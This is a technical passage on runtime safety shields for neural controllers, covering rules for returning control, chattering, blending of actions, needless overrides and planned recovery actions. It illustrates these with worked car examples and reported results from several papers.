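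If a model is available, the threshold can vary with the state. For the one-variable system, λ(s) = 10 − 8|s| is safe because |s′| is at most 0.8|s| + 0.1(10 − 8|s|) = 1. At s = 0 the rule accepts everything the one-step rule does, and at s = 0.5 it accepts −7 to 5, refusing only strong actions away from the nearer limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a learned method with a similar aim, which gives a safety policy's action more weight as the margin shrinks. On a simulated cart-pole, this weight rises mainly once the margin falls below about 0.3. The method also ran on a real cart-pole at 50 decisions a second. Both approaches need a measure of how close the system is to danger, while Aegis's fixed threshold does not.

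## Handing control back, and the problem of rapid switching

An override lasts one control period, so a shield also needs a rule for the next one. It can leave the backup program in control permanently, test the network's next proposed action as usual, or keep the backup program in control until the system is well inside the invariant. These rules are equally safe if the shield tests every network action before executing it, but they differ in how smoothly the system moves and how much of the network's performance they preserve.

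### Permanent and momentary takeovers

In the original Simplex systems, an unverified controller that issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand, according to Phan and colleagues. This suits a factory that has just installed a software upgrade, because an unrecoverable command there probably means that the upgrade has a bug, which an engineer should find before the program runs again.

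A neural policy usually performs well in most states and badly in a few, so a permanent takeover loses that good performance because of one mistake. In the running example, the shield first rejects the network's action at 10.2 m/s with 0.586 m of margin. If the backup program then keeps control, the car brakes for 21 periods and stays stopped 0.586 m from the wall, even if the network would have proposed gentle braking next.

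The one-step rule of Zhu and colleagues goes to the other extreme. It returns control to the network as soon as one of the network's proposals passes the test, so the backup program never acts for longer than the test requires. However, the rule depends only on the current state and the network's proposed action, and it keeps no record of which controller acted last. Control can therefore alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering.

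### Why a rule without memory chatters

The safety proof requires the backup program only to keep the system inside the invariant, not to move it away from the edge. Full braking slows the car but leaves its margin unchanged, so the network regains control with no more margin than it had when the shield overrode it.

Suppose the network always proposes full acceleration, which costs 0.14v + 0.014 metres of margin per period. The shield accepts it again after 13 periods of braking, when the car has slowed to 3.7 m/s. From there the run continues as follows:

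| Periods | Controller | Speed afterwards | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | backup program | 3.7 m/s | 0.586 m |
| 1 | network | 3.9 m/s | 0.054 m |
| 8 | backup program | 0 | 0.054 m |
| 1 | network | 0.2 m/s | 0.040 m |
| 1 | backup program | 0 | 0.040 m |
| 1 | network | 0.2 m/s | 0.026 m |
| 1 | backup program | 0 | 0.026 m |
| 1 | network | 0.2 m/s | 0.012 m |
| 1 | backup program | 0 | 0.012 m |

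The single acceleration at 3.7 m/s uses nearly all the margin, and the car has to brake to a stop. A stationary car needs only 1.4 cm of margin to accelerate for one period, so the shield returns control to the network. At 0.2 m/s, the next acceleration would need 4.2 cm, which the car no longer has, so it has to brake again. The car moves forward three times in this way, by 1.4 cm each time, until it is 1.2 cm from the wall and the shield blocks all further acceleration.

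Control switches nine times in under three seconds, including the first takeover. The car never leaves the invariant, so the proof holds throughout, but each switch changes the commanded acceleration by 7 m/s². In some systems, abrupt changes are harmful in themselves. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pacemaker with two controllers, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute can make the patient dizzy.

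### The platoon and the oscillator

In many of the systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the number of overrides was close to the number of runs in which the network failed without a shield. The quadcopter had 182 failures and 185 overrides, and a platoon of four cars had 8 of each. The gap was much larger in three systems:

| System | State variables | Failures in 1,000 runs, network alone | Overrides | Overrides per failure |
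|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 38 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 27 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 253 |

The cars in the platoon must keep a safe distance from each other. The oscillator switches between modes and feeds its signal through a filter, whose output must stay below a threshold. It is a different system from the Duffing oscillator in the earlier section.

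Zhu and colleagues attribute the figures for the platoon and the oscillator more to the networks than to the backup programs. In the platoon, the program corrects an unsafe action, and the network proposes another in the next period. The system reaches states that the network can handle only after several corrections. They report that every state in which the platoon's shield intervened was unsafe.

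Without a shield, the network often took the oscillator back and forth across the safety threshold. They found that 74 per cent of the shield's overrides prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the heavy penalty for unsafe states during synthesis. This network led to so many unsafe states that synthesis favoured safety over imitating the network. The shield added 21 per cent to the running time, more than in any of their other main benchmarks.

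These figures show that a network can run into the same boundary repeatedly, but not how fast control switched back and forth. Twenty-seven overrides could be one unbroken stretch of backup control, like the car's first 13, or 27 separate takeovers. The description of the platoon suggests unbroken stretches. To measure chattering, the researchers would have had to count changes of controller as well as overrides.

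### Waiting until there is room

To prevent chattering, the shield can record which controller acted last and set a stricter condition for regaining control than for keeping it. Thermostats use the same idea, called hysteresis. A heater that switches on below 19° and off above 21° doesn't switch repeatedly when the temperature hovers around 20°.

For the car, the return condition could demand enough margin for five full accelerations in a row. Over 0.5 s, these cost

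1.4 × (0.5v + 0.25) = 0.7v + 0.35 metres.

With a margin of 0.586 m, the car meets this condition only below about 0.34 m/s. Braking from 10.2 m/s therefore takes 20 periods instead of 13, and the network regains control at 0.2 m/s. The car then accelerates five times, to 1.2 m/s, which leaves 0.096 m of margin. The shield blocks the sixth acceleration, and the car stops three periods later. Even a stationary car needs 0.35 m of margin to meet the condition, so the network never regains control.

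| Policy | Overrides until the final stop | Network's actions | Changes of controller | Final distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never return | 21 | 0 | 1 | 58.6 cm |
| Test every proposal afresh | 24 | 4 | 9 | 1.2 cm |
| Return with room for five accelerations | 23 | 5 | 3 | 9.6 cm |

The number of overrides hardly differs between the last two policies, but under the stricter condition the network doesn't regain control until the car has almost stopped. That would be a real drawback in a task where there is good reason to keep moving at 3 m/s. A network whose task is to park within 5 cm of the wall could still do so if it approached carefully enough never to be overridden, but a single override with less than 0.35 m of margin would prevent it from ever regaining control.

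A fixed threshold, such as returning control once h is at least 1 m, would never return control here because nothing the car can do increases its margin. A fixed threshold makes sense only if the backup program can gain margin, for example by reversing away from the wall. The threshold 0.7v + 0.35 works in this example because braking reduces the margin the network needs, while the car's actual margin stays the same.

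### A return condition from the barrier certificate

Damare and colleagues derive a return condition from the same barrier certificate that they use for the override test. With η for the control period and ḣ for the rate of change of the margin, their shield returns control if

h ≥ mη|ḣ|,

where m is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. If the margin kept falling at its present rate, it would last for at least m periods. The state must also lie inside the box of admissible states after its limits have moved inwards by the furthest that each variable can travel in m periods under any action.

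The condition is a heuristic, because the margin may not keep falling at the same rate. If the car's network proposes full acceleration, the margin falls at 1.4v metres per second, and for m = 5 the condition becomes h ≥ 0.7v. If the box is large enough, the network regains control at 0.7 m/s, after 19 periods of braking. But it can then accelerate only three times, because each acceleration increases the speed, which makes the next one reduce the margin faster. At rest the rate is zero, so a stationary car satisfies the condition with any margin, and the lurching near the wall returns.

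Using the largest possible rate instead would guarantee m periods without an override, but Damare and colleagues decided against it because it might leave the backup program in control for too long. On their microgrid, the network regained control from all 19 states that their attack algorithm had found. This took 7 or 8 periods on average with m = 2, depending on the configuration, and 16 to 19 with m = 4. At 3.2 milliseconds per period, even the longest average is only about 0.06 s.

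They also state that the return condition does not affect safety. This would be true if the network's actions always had to pass the override test. But in their decision logic, the shield applies the test only if the network was already in control. If the backup program was in control and the return condition holds, the network's next action goes to the motors untested.

Damare and colleagues write ḣ as a function of the state alone, without saying which action it assumes, and this can cause a problem in the car example. The backup program is acting when the shield evaluates the condition, so an engineer might well compute the rate for full braking. That rate is zero, which reduces the condition to h ≥ 0.

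With m = 2 and a box that covers distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, the shield overrides the network at 10.2 m/s, and the car brakes for one period. The car is then 9.995 m from the wall at 9.7 m/s, inside the shrunken box, with a margin of 0.586 m. The return condition holds, so the network accelerates without a test. This reduces the margin by 1.372 m, to −0.786 m. The shield overrides the network again at the next decision, but the car still hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

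Computing the rate for the network's proposed action would prevent this crash, but not every crash. For example, a stationary car 5 mm from the wall has a rate of zero, so it passes the check if the box includes such states. One period of acceleration then moves it 10 mm, which is enough to hit the wall.

The remedy is to hand control back to the neural policy only if the return condition holds and the policy's proposed action passes the override test. With this extra check, the return condition cannot affect safety, so designers can use any heuristic for it. The 19 microgrid runs stayed safe without the check, but a safety proof can't rely on those results.

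### An inner region for returning

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) makes the first action after a return of control safe by restricting where returns may happen. SOTER is a programming framework for robots that pairs each unverified component with a verified backup program. It uses an outer region, which the backup program never leaves, and an inner region. The shield takes control from the unverified component if any actions could take the robot out of the outer region within two decision periods, and gives it back once the robot is in the inner region.

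The regions must meet two requirements:

- From the inner region, no controller can take the robot out of the outer region within two decision periods.
- From anywhere in the outer region, the backup program eventually brings the robot into the inner region and keeps it there for at least one period.

The first requirement means that the action after a return needs no separate test, because the region already allows for the worst action. The second requirement guarantees that the unverified component will get control back. The safety proof doesn't use this second requirement, so a system that violates it can still be safe, but may stay under backup control forever.

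The car violates it. Two periods of full acceleration require 0.28v + 0.056 metres, so a stationary car less than 5.6 cm from the wall can never reach an inner region that meets the first requirement by braking. It would need a backup program that can reverse.

Desai and colleagues say that the first requirement also prevents the shield from taking control away again immediately. It guarantees the unverified component only one full period of control. At the next decision, the shield again checks two periods ahead, and the component may have reached a state from which only one period is sure to be safe. Guaranteeing a longer stay requires a smaller inner region than the first requirement does.

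In their drone experiment, Desai and colleagues chose the largest inner region allowed. This makes the return test the opposite of the override test, so the rule has no hysteresis. When the car starts at 12 m and 10 m/s with a network that always accelerates, SOTER's rule with the largest inner region returns control 11 times before the car stops, compared with four times for the one-step rule. Desai and colleagues note that a larger inner region lets the unverified component act more often but can also cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

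This worked for the drone because its backup program pushes it away from obstacles instead of merely stopping it. The drone flew a course in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, which sometimes led to collisions, in 14 seconds with the shield, and in 24 seconds with the backup program alone. In 104 hours of simulated flight, backup programs took control 109 times, and the unverified controllers had control more than 96 per cent of the time. The simulated drone crashed 34 times. Each time, the shield had triggered the switch, but the computer didn't run the backup program in time.

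The same drone has a second shield for its battery, with a much wider gap. It makes the drone land when the charge might otherwise fall too low for a safe landing, and returns control only when the charge is above 85 per cent. This makes chattering practically impossible, but because landing doesn't recharge the battery, the shield returns control only if somebody recharges it.

### Simulating the network before it returns

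SOTER's rule assumes worst-case behavior from the controller that is about to take over. In Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture, the shield can instead simulate the actual network in control for T steps from the current state. It returns control if none of the network's simulated actions would trigger an override.

Simulating the network's next five actions can return control much sooner. Suppose the car's network proposes full acceleration once, at 10.2 m/s, but would brake at 4.5 m/s² from then on. After a single override, the car is travelling at 9.7 m/s with 0.586 m of margin. The network's next five actions would use 0.1 × 4.29 = 0.43 m of that margin, so the simulation returns control immediately. The condition that allows for five full accelerations would have delayed the return by 20 periods.

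The simulation could be wrong, for instance because the model is inaccurate or the network includes randomness. Phan and colleagues therefore require that whenever the return condition holds, the override condition is false for every possible action. Simulating one network can't show that this requirement is met, but for safety it is enough to test each action as the network proposes it.

The paper's other rule returns control to the network when the system is more than a distance ε from any state in which the shield would override it. The printed formula uses the largest distance to such a state, which would exceed ε for nearly any system. The accompanying text makes clear that it should use the smallest.

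They used a version of this rule for a rover that drives to a target between obstacles. The rover moves at up to 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. It regains the use of its network when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away:

- 0.4 m for five periods at full speed
- 0.2 m for braking
- 0.2 m that it must always keep clear
- 0.01 m for what its distance sensors might miss between them

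The rover's backup program can increase the safety margin by stopping the rover, turning it in a randomly chosen safe direction and driving until the return condition holds.

The condition prevents rapid switching, but it keeps the backup program in control for a long time. The shield took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the backup program was in control for 70,974 periods in total, or about 156 periods (16 seconds) per affected run. In a separate test from 1,000 starting positions, the network's runs lasted only 139 periods on average, though some ended early because of an unrecoverable action. Phan and colleagues report that the exact values of T and ε made little difference in their experiments.

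### Retraining the network while it waits

A return condition can postpone the next refusal, but the network may still repeat its mistake in the same situation. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the backup program is in control. During this time, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulation computes the result of each one a step ahead. In the rover example, the network receives a penalty of 20,000 for an action that the shield would refuse, and otherwise a reward that depends on the rover's distance from the target.

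Phan and colleagues tested the rover's network without a shield, from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The network became safer from the start, though it also timed out more often for a while. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the retraining concentrates on situations where the network had gone wrong.

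A network that learns only from the backup program's replacement actions gets no sign that its own proposals were bad, so it continues to depend on the shield. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some networks this way and others on their own refused actions, with a penalty. When tested from 1,000 starting states, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks never did so in 500 steps.

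The architecture also worked on a simulated artificial pancreas, whose backup program turns off the insulin pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The shield took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Damare and colleagues retrained their microgrid networks in the same way and found that a stricter return condition helped. With m = 2, the retrained networks still failed from some of the states found by the attack algorithm, but with m = 3 or 4 they failed from none. The longer wait gave them about 1.6 to 2.4 times as many periods of retraining. The result is encouraging, but the test used the same 19 states as the retraining, so it is weak evidence of how the networks would handle other attacks.

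Retraining doesn't make the override test unnecessary. The retrained network has no more of a safety proof than the old one had.

### When switching itself is the problem

The induction behind the one-step rule proves safety for any pattern of switching, but it doesn't prove stability, which means that the system settles down after a disturbance, as when a robot returns to its path. Two controllers that are each stable can form an unstable system if control alternates between them.

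For example, suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and two controllers are each meant to bring both numbers to zero. In each step, controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings the state to zero within two steps. From (0, 1), for instance, A moves the state to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). But if A and B take turns, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16), with the nonzero number doubling at every step.

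A shield with a proved invariant would stop this growth before the state became unsafe, but the system might never settle. In the example, the system settles if each controller acts for at least two steps before the other takes over. Control theorists call this minimum the dwell time.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a dwell time as the return condition for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Their backup program steers towards a point further along the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. In simulations from many starting states, it took at most 12.45 s to bring the robot back to the path, so the network has to wait at least that long after each takeover. The network's proposed action must also pass the safety test, which avoids the gap in the microgrid's decision logic.

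On a 70-metre track with square corners, the results were:

| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Network with shield | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Backup program alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |

The shield kept the robot within its limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the backup program alone. At this speed it covered about 6 m in 12.45 s, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 m long, so the next corner was close by the time the network regained control. On a gently curving track, the shield apparently never had to intervene, and the robot drove as fast as with the network alone.

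The wait doesn't guarantee stability either. The usual dwell-time theorems assume that both controllers are stable, and nobody has proved this for the network. The wait is meant only to ensure that the robot has settled on the path before the network acts again, and even this relies on simulations. With a poorly trained network, the shielded robot strayed 0.936 m from the path, although the simulations had suggested a maximum of 0.681 m.

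*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's earlier fixed wait with a condition on the robot's state. It uses a function V that measures how far the robot is from following its path perfectly, in both position and heading. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse in which the backup program is provably stable. The shield returns control when V ≤ αc, where α is a number between 0 and 1, so a robot that recovers quickly doesn't have to wait as long as the slowest case needs. The gap between αc and c provides hysteresis, which should reduce the wear that chattering causes in motors and brakes.

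Jäger and colleagues argue that a dwell time is unnecessary because the system is stable inside the ellipse however often control switches. But their proof shows only that V decreases under the backup program. A network could increase V whenever it has control, and the robot might then move back and forth forever between the inner ellipse and the point where the backup takes over. Their algorithm also executes the first action the network chooses after regaining control, without testing it. This is safe only if the inner ellipse leaves enough room for the worst action, which is SOTER's first requirement.

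### Mixing the two actions

Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to blend the two controllers' actions. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the system receives

w × (network's action) + (1 − w) × (backup program's action).

An ordinary override rule uses only w = 1 and w = 0. A blend can move gradually from one to the other.

Ramakrishna and colleagues tried this on a small remote-controlled car that steers by camera, blending a neural network with a conventional lane-detection program. A learning algorithm chose the weights and the speed, and was rewarded for driving fast and staying near the middle of the track. The blended car left the track 60 per cent less often than the network alone and reached an optimised speed of 0.4 m/s. The lane-detection program never received a weight above 0.2 in the reported combinations, so it made only small adjustments to the network's output.

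They recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate an occasional violation. Their second controller also wasn't a verified backup program. In curves at 0.65 m/s, it left the track ten times in ten laps, compared with eight times for the network.

Blending invalidates the safety proof even with a verified backup program, because the proof covers only the program's own actions. At 10.2 m/s with a margin of 0.586 m, an equal blend of full acceleration and full braking makes the car brake at 1.5 m/s². This uses 0.709 m, more than the margin, so the car leaves the invariant and will hit the wall. Two safe actions can also make an unsafe blend. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger and colleagues add that the two actions can cancel each other out and leave the system stuck in a state that is neither controller's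 target.

The one-step test can restore the proof if the shield applies it to the blended action and uses the backup program's action alone whenever the blended action fails the test. The induction still holds because it does not depend on where the tested action came from.

For the car at 10.2 m/s, a blend passes only if the network's weight is at most about 0.41. With a weight of 0.4, the car brakes at 2.2 m/s², which leaves 2.1 cm of margin. In the next period the same blend would use 55 cm of margin, so it fails the check and the car brakes fully. The blend softens the change from acceleration to full braking by spreading it over two periods, or a fifth of a second.

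## Needless overrides and overcautious backup actions

A shield can reduce performance in two ways. It can reject a safe action, which is a needless override, or it can correctly reject an unsafe action but replace it with one far more cautious than the situation requires. The car's first override was of the second kind. At 10.2 m/s with 0.586 m of margin, full acceleration would have made a crash unavoidable, so the shield was right to reject it. Braking at 2.1 m/s² would have passed the test, but the backup program braked at 5 m/s². A more permissive override rule would not have changed this, because it helps only with needless overrides.

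### Where needless overrides come from

The main source of needless overrides is an invariant that leaves out recoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* illustrates this with two cart-pole runs that start outside the invariant. The backup program brings the system back inside in one run, but the system leaves the safe region in the other. A one-step rule would refuse an action that led to either starting point, because neither is proven safe. A short simulation horizon also causes needless overrides, as with the car that could not exceed 4.5 m/s on an empty road.

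Limited sensing also shrinks the set, as it did for the car that had to assume a wall just beyond its sensors' range. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, make the same assumption for robots that discover obstacles as they drive. Each robot also keeps its old restrictions until it can compute a new shield that covers its current state.

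A small invariant causes no needless overrides if the network stays inside it. The pendulum with the 90° limit has a small invariant, but the shield never overrode the network in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues.

The second source is adding worst-case allowances together. Suppose the car's instruments read 10 m/s, and the shield allows for the worn brakes and sensor errors described earlier. Because the shield tests only the current state, it must also assume the worst action for the next period.

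| What the shield allows for | Distance it requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing (brakes give 5 m/s², readings are exact) | 10.00 m |
| Brakes as weak as 4.5 m/s² | 11.11 m |
| Also a speed reading 0.1 m/s too low | 11.33 m |
| Also a distance reading 0.1 m too long | 11.43 m |
| Also full acceleration for the next period | 12.91 m |

If the brakes and readings are good and the network proposes braking at 4 m/s², the car needs only 10.20 m. Between 10.20 m and 12.91 m, the shield overrides a sensible action. Each allowance is reasonable and the proof depends on all of them, but they will seldom all be at their worst at once. Testing the proposed action instead of the worst one reduces the required distance to 11.54 m, which removes about half of the excess.

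A shield can also become overcautious when it predicts whole sets of states, because its overestimates compound. Suppose a system's possible states form a square that turns by 45° at every step without growing. A shield that stores only upright boxes must enclose the turned box in a new one at each step, and each new box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn and is still its original size, but the box is 16 times as wide. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem, known as the wrapping effect, as a cause of premature switching to the backup program. They reduce it by enclosing the states in curved shapes defined by polynomials and by splitting large sets into smaller ones.

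### Re-running without the override

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* recounts that the work that brought shields to reinforcement learning required a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. Checking the second requirement means counting unnecessary overrides. Shi and colleagues call an override unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. In a simulator, the obvious way to test this is to return to the moment of the override, let the network's action through and see whether a violation follows.

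Whether an override was needless depends on what the shield does afterwards. Suppose the car again has 12 m left and is moving at 10 m/s, and the shield assumes brakes of 4.5 m/s² when they really give 5 m/s². The shield refuses full acceleration. If it had allowed it, one period later the car would have 10.99 m left at 10.2 m/s and would need 10.40 m to stop. If the shield were still active, it would then brake and the car would stay safe, so the override was needless. If the shield were off from then on and the network kept accelerating, the car would crash, so the same override was necessary.

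With this network, the shield overrides four times in a row before returning control at 8 m/s. Each is needless if the other overrides remain in place, because the car's true margin is 2 m throughout and a single acceleration uses at most 1.414 m. But removing every override leads to a crash. Testing overrides one at a time can therefore make a necessary shield look superfluous.

Even with a clear definition, the number of necessary overrides need not match the number of failures the network would have had alone, because every override puts the system on a new path. In the oscillator test by Zhu and colleagues, about 69,000 overrides prevented an unsafe decision, although the network alone failed in only 371 runs. The larger figure must count individual decisions, so we can infer little from it about how many runs the shield rescued.

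Corsi and colleagues avoid re-running by defining necessity in terms of the worst case. An override is necessary if, without it, some disturbance could have pushed the system out of the shield's domain, the set of states where the shield can guarantee safety. It doesn't matter whether that disturbance would have occurred. By this definition the car's override was necessary, because without it the car would have left the cautious shield's domain.

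The definition is weak because it uses the shield's own domain. A one-step rule never rejects an action whose predicted state stays in its invariant, so it satisfies the definition with any invariant, however small. The definition is strict only when the domain is as large as possible. Corsi and colleagues ensure this by deriving their shield from the maximally permissive controller, which allows every action that any safe controller could allow. Cano and colleagues obtain such a controller on their grid by exhaustive marking.

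Override rates are also hard to compare between shields. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the rate as the share of states in which the shield overrides, averaged over the states that the shielded system itself visits. Two shields on the same network are therefore measured on different states. The rate also depends on the length of the run. After the accelerating car has stopped 1.2 cm from the wall, the shield overrides the same proposal every tenth of a second, so a longer run gives a higher rate.

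The most careful use of re-running is a study of robot arms that neural networks control from camera images and written instructions. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of the simulator and the network every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran on from these saved states 128,340 times, either letting the network continue or first using a scripted recovery that made the arm pause and pull back. One network failed in 66 runs on a set of difficult tasks. In 14 of these runs, the network had at least an even chance of succeeding from some saved state if it simply continued. With the scripted recovery also available, the number rose to 34. Whether failure could still be avoided from a given state therefore depended on which interventions were available, as it did for the car.

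Such comparisons need an exact replay, or the difference between two runs may be due to chance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked 3,000 replays, and all of them reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But a stricter test exposed a mismatch in the simulated camera noise, and they had to repeat the affected runs.

They also calculated how many needless interventions would cancel the benefit of an alarm that stops the arm and restarts the task. For every 1,000 successful runs there were about 159 failures, all of them timeouts. Stopping a failure at the very start would save as much time as 0.23 restarts take, or 36 restarts across all the failures. A needless stop loses about 1.24 restarts' worth of time, including the new attempt, so 29 needless stops would cancel the benefit. Across both networks tested, even an alarm that caught every failure would lose time overall if it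 interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. A shield that prevents crashes can make many more needless stops before they outweigh its benefit, because a crash does far more harm than a timeout, but the same calculation applies once someone has assigned a value to each.

### What a richer invariant buys

If the invariant is too small, engineers can let the solver use a higher-degree polynomial, which can follow the edge of the recoverable set more closely. Zhu and colleagues tried this on three systems. The coefficient counts below are for a general polynomial of the given degree.

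| System | Degree | Coefficients | Overrides | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 70 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 495 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 153 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 4,845 | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | 735,471 | none found in two hours | – |

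Degree 8 is worthwhile for the pendulum, where it removes 24 per cent of the overrides and adds one percentage point of running time, but not for the self-driving task. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 removes 14 per cent of the platoon's overrides and adds almost no running time, but the solver took 540 seconds instead of 173. For the pendulum and the self-driving car, the solver found no adequate invariant of degree 2 within two hours.

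The number of coefficients explains part of this pattern. The self-driving car has four state variables and the pendulum two, so raising the degree adds far more terms for the car. But it can't explain all of it, since the platoon's overhead barely rose when its number of coefficients grew more than thirtyfold. Perhaps most of those coefficients were zero, or the platoon's larger network took up most of the running time.

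Raising the polynomial's degree does not guarantee a larger invariant, because the solver accepts any polynomial that satisfies the conditions and does not search for the one with the largest set. The best invariant of degree 8 is at least as large as the best of degree 4, since any degree-4 polynomial can be written as one of degree 8 with some coefficients at zero, but the solver may not find it.

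These counts are useful only for comparing degrees. In their main results, Zhu and colleagues report 65 overrides for the pendulum, 236 for the self-driving car and 1,080 for the platoon, all with degree 4. They don't explain why the counts here are 35 to 620 times as high.

### Recovery regret

Even a perfect invariant leaves the second cost. When a robot is about to hit an obstacle, the backup program of an ordinary model predictive shield simply stops it, although the robot could have driven round. Banerjee and colleagues measure what this costs with a quantity called recovery regret:

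RR = E[ I(s) × (V*(s) − Q*(s, b(s))) ].

Here I(s) is 1 if the shield overrides in state s and 0 otherwise, and b(s) is the backup program's action. V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from s, and Q*(s, b(s)) is the total if the backup program chooses the first action and all later actions are optimal. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. E is the average over the states that the shielded system visits, with later states discounted in the same way.

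Recovery regret can look small even when overrides lose a lot of reward. Suppose a robot stands in front of a gate, the reward for going through is worth 10 to it now, and γ is 0.99. Waiting one step reduces this value to 9.9, so one override loses 0.1. If the shield overrides at every step forever, the recovery regret is still only 0.1, although the robot never collects anything. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the reward lost over the whole run, which here is the full 10.

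### Planning the replacement action

Dynamic model predictive shielding, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, keeps the override test and changes only the replacement:

1. If the network's action leads to a recoverable state, accept it.
2. Otherwise, search for a sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states and promises the most reward, and take its first action.
3. If the search finds no such sequence, let the backup program act.

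All three cases lead to another recoverable state, so the induction from model predictive shielding still holds. The backup program now also serves to test the states the planner considers.

The planner scores an n-step plan by

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward for one step and Q is the network's own learned estimate of the reward to come after the plan ends. Without Q, the planner would be short-sighted. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side, with a puddle beyond it on the right that would cost reward. The puddle is too far away for the plan to reach, but Q is lower on that side, so the planner goes left.

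The network also learns from each override. It receives a large penalty for the rejected action, and the planner's action goes into its training data with the reward it earned. A better network gives better estimates of Q, which improve the next plans.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the plan length n grows. Only the last term of a plan's score relies on an estimate, Q. If Q is wrong by at most B, the score of any plan is wrong by at most Bγⁿ, so the chosen plan can fall short of the best by at most 2Bγⁿ, plus any loss from an imperfect search. The bound is weak for short plans. With γ = 0.99, five steps reduce it by 5 per cent, and halving it takes 69 steps. The accuracy of Q, which comes from training, matters much more.

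### Where the planner helps

Banerjee and colleagues report that their method made 76 per cent fewer overrides than ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method, and earned 29 per cent higher return on 13 tasks. The 29 per cent is the difference as a share of the new method's return. As a share of the older method's return, the gain is 41 per cent.

The eight tasks with moving obstacles or rotating walls produced all the overrides. Each used either a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction ("free") or one with two driven wheels. The figures are averages per run after training:

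| Task | Overrides, ordinary | Overrides, planner | Return, ordinary | Return, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate, free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| One gate, two-wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two gates, free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two gates, two-wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
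| Two thick gates, free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Both methods use the same override test, so the drop in overrides comes from where the replacement action leaves the vehicle and what the network learns there, not from a more permissive rule. At the thick gates, the ordinary backup program pushes the free vehicle away from the opening, the network steers straight back, and the shield overrides it again. Most vehicles using this backup program never got past the first gate, even at the end of training. The planner takes the vehicle through the gate, so the network learns about what lies beyond it.

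With a single gate there is little to improve, and the returns are nearly equal. The two-wheeled vehicle among moving obstacles also gains little, and its override counts varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 39.9 for both methods) that the difference may be partly due to chance.

On the five tasks with a static environment, neither method needed any overrides by the end. Returns were identical on two, and ordinary shielding did slightly better at driving an underpowered car up a hill (85.1 against 81.2). The other two, in which a robot must reach a goal near a fixed obstacle, account for 58 per cent of the planner's total gain in return. On one of these, ordinary shielding averaged 8.6 over five training runs with a standard deviation of 47.9, almost exactly what four good runs and one very bad one would give. The overall percentage gain in return is therefore shaky, though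 the results at the thick gates are convincing.

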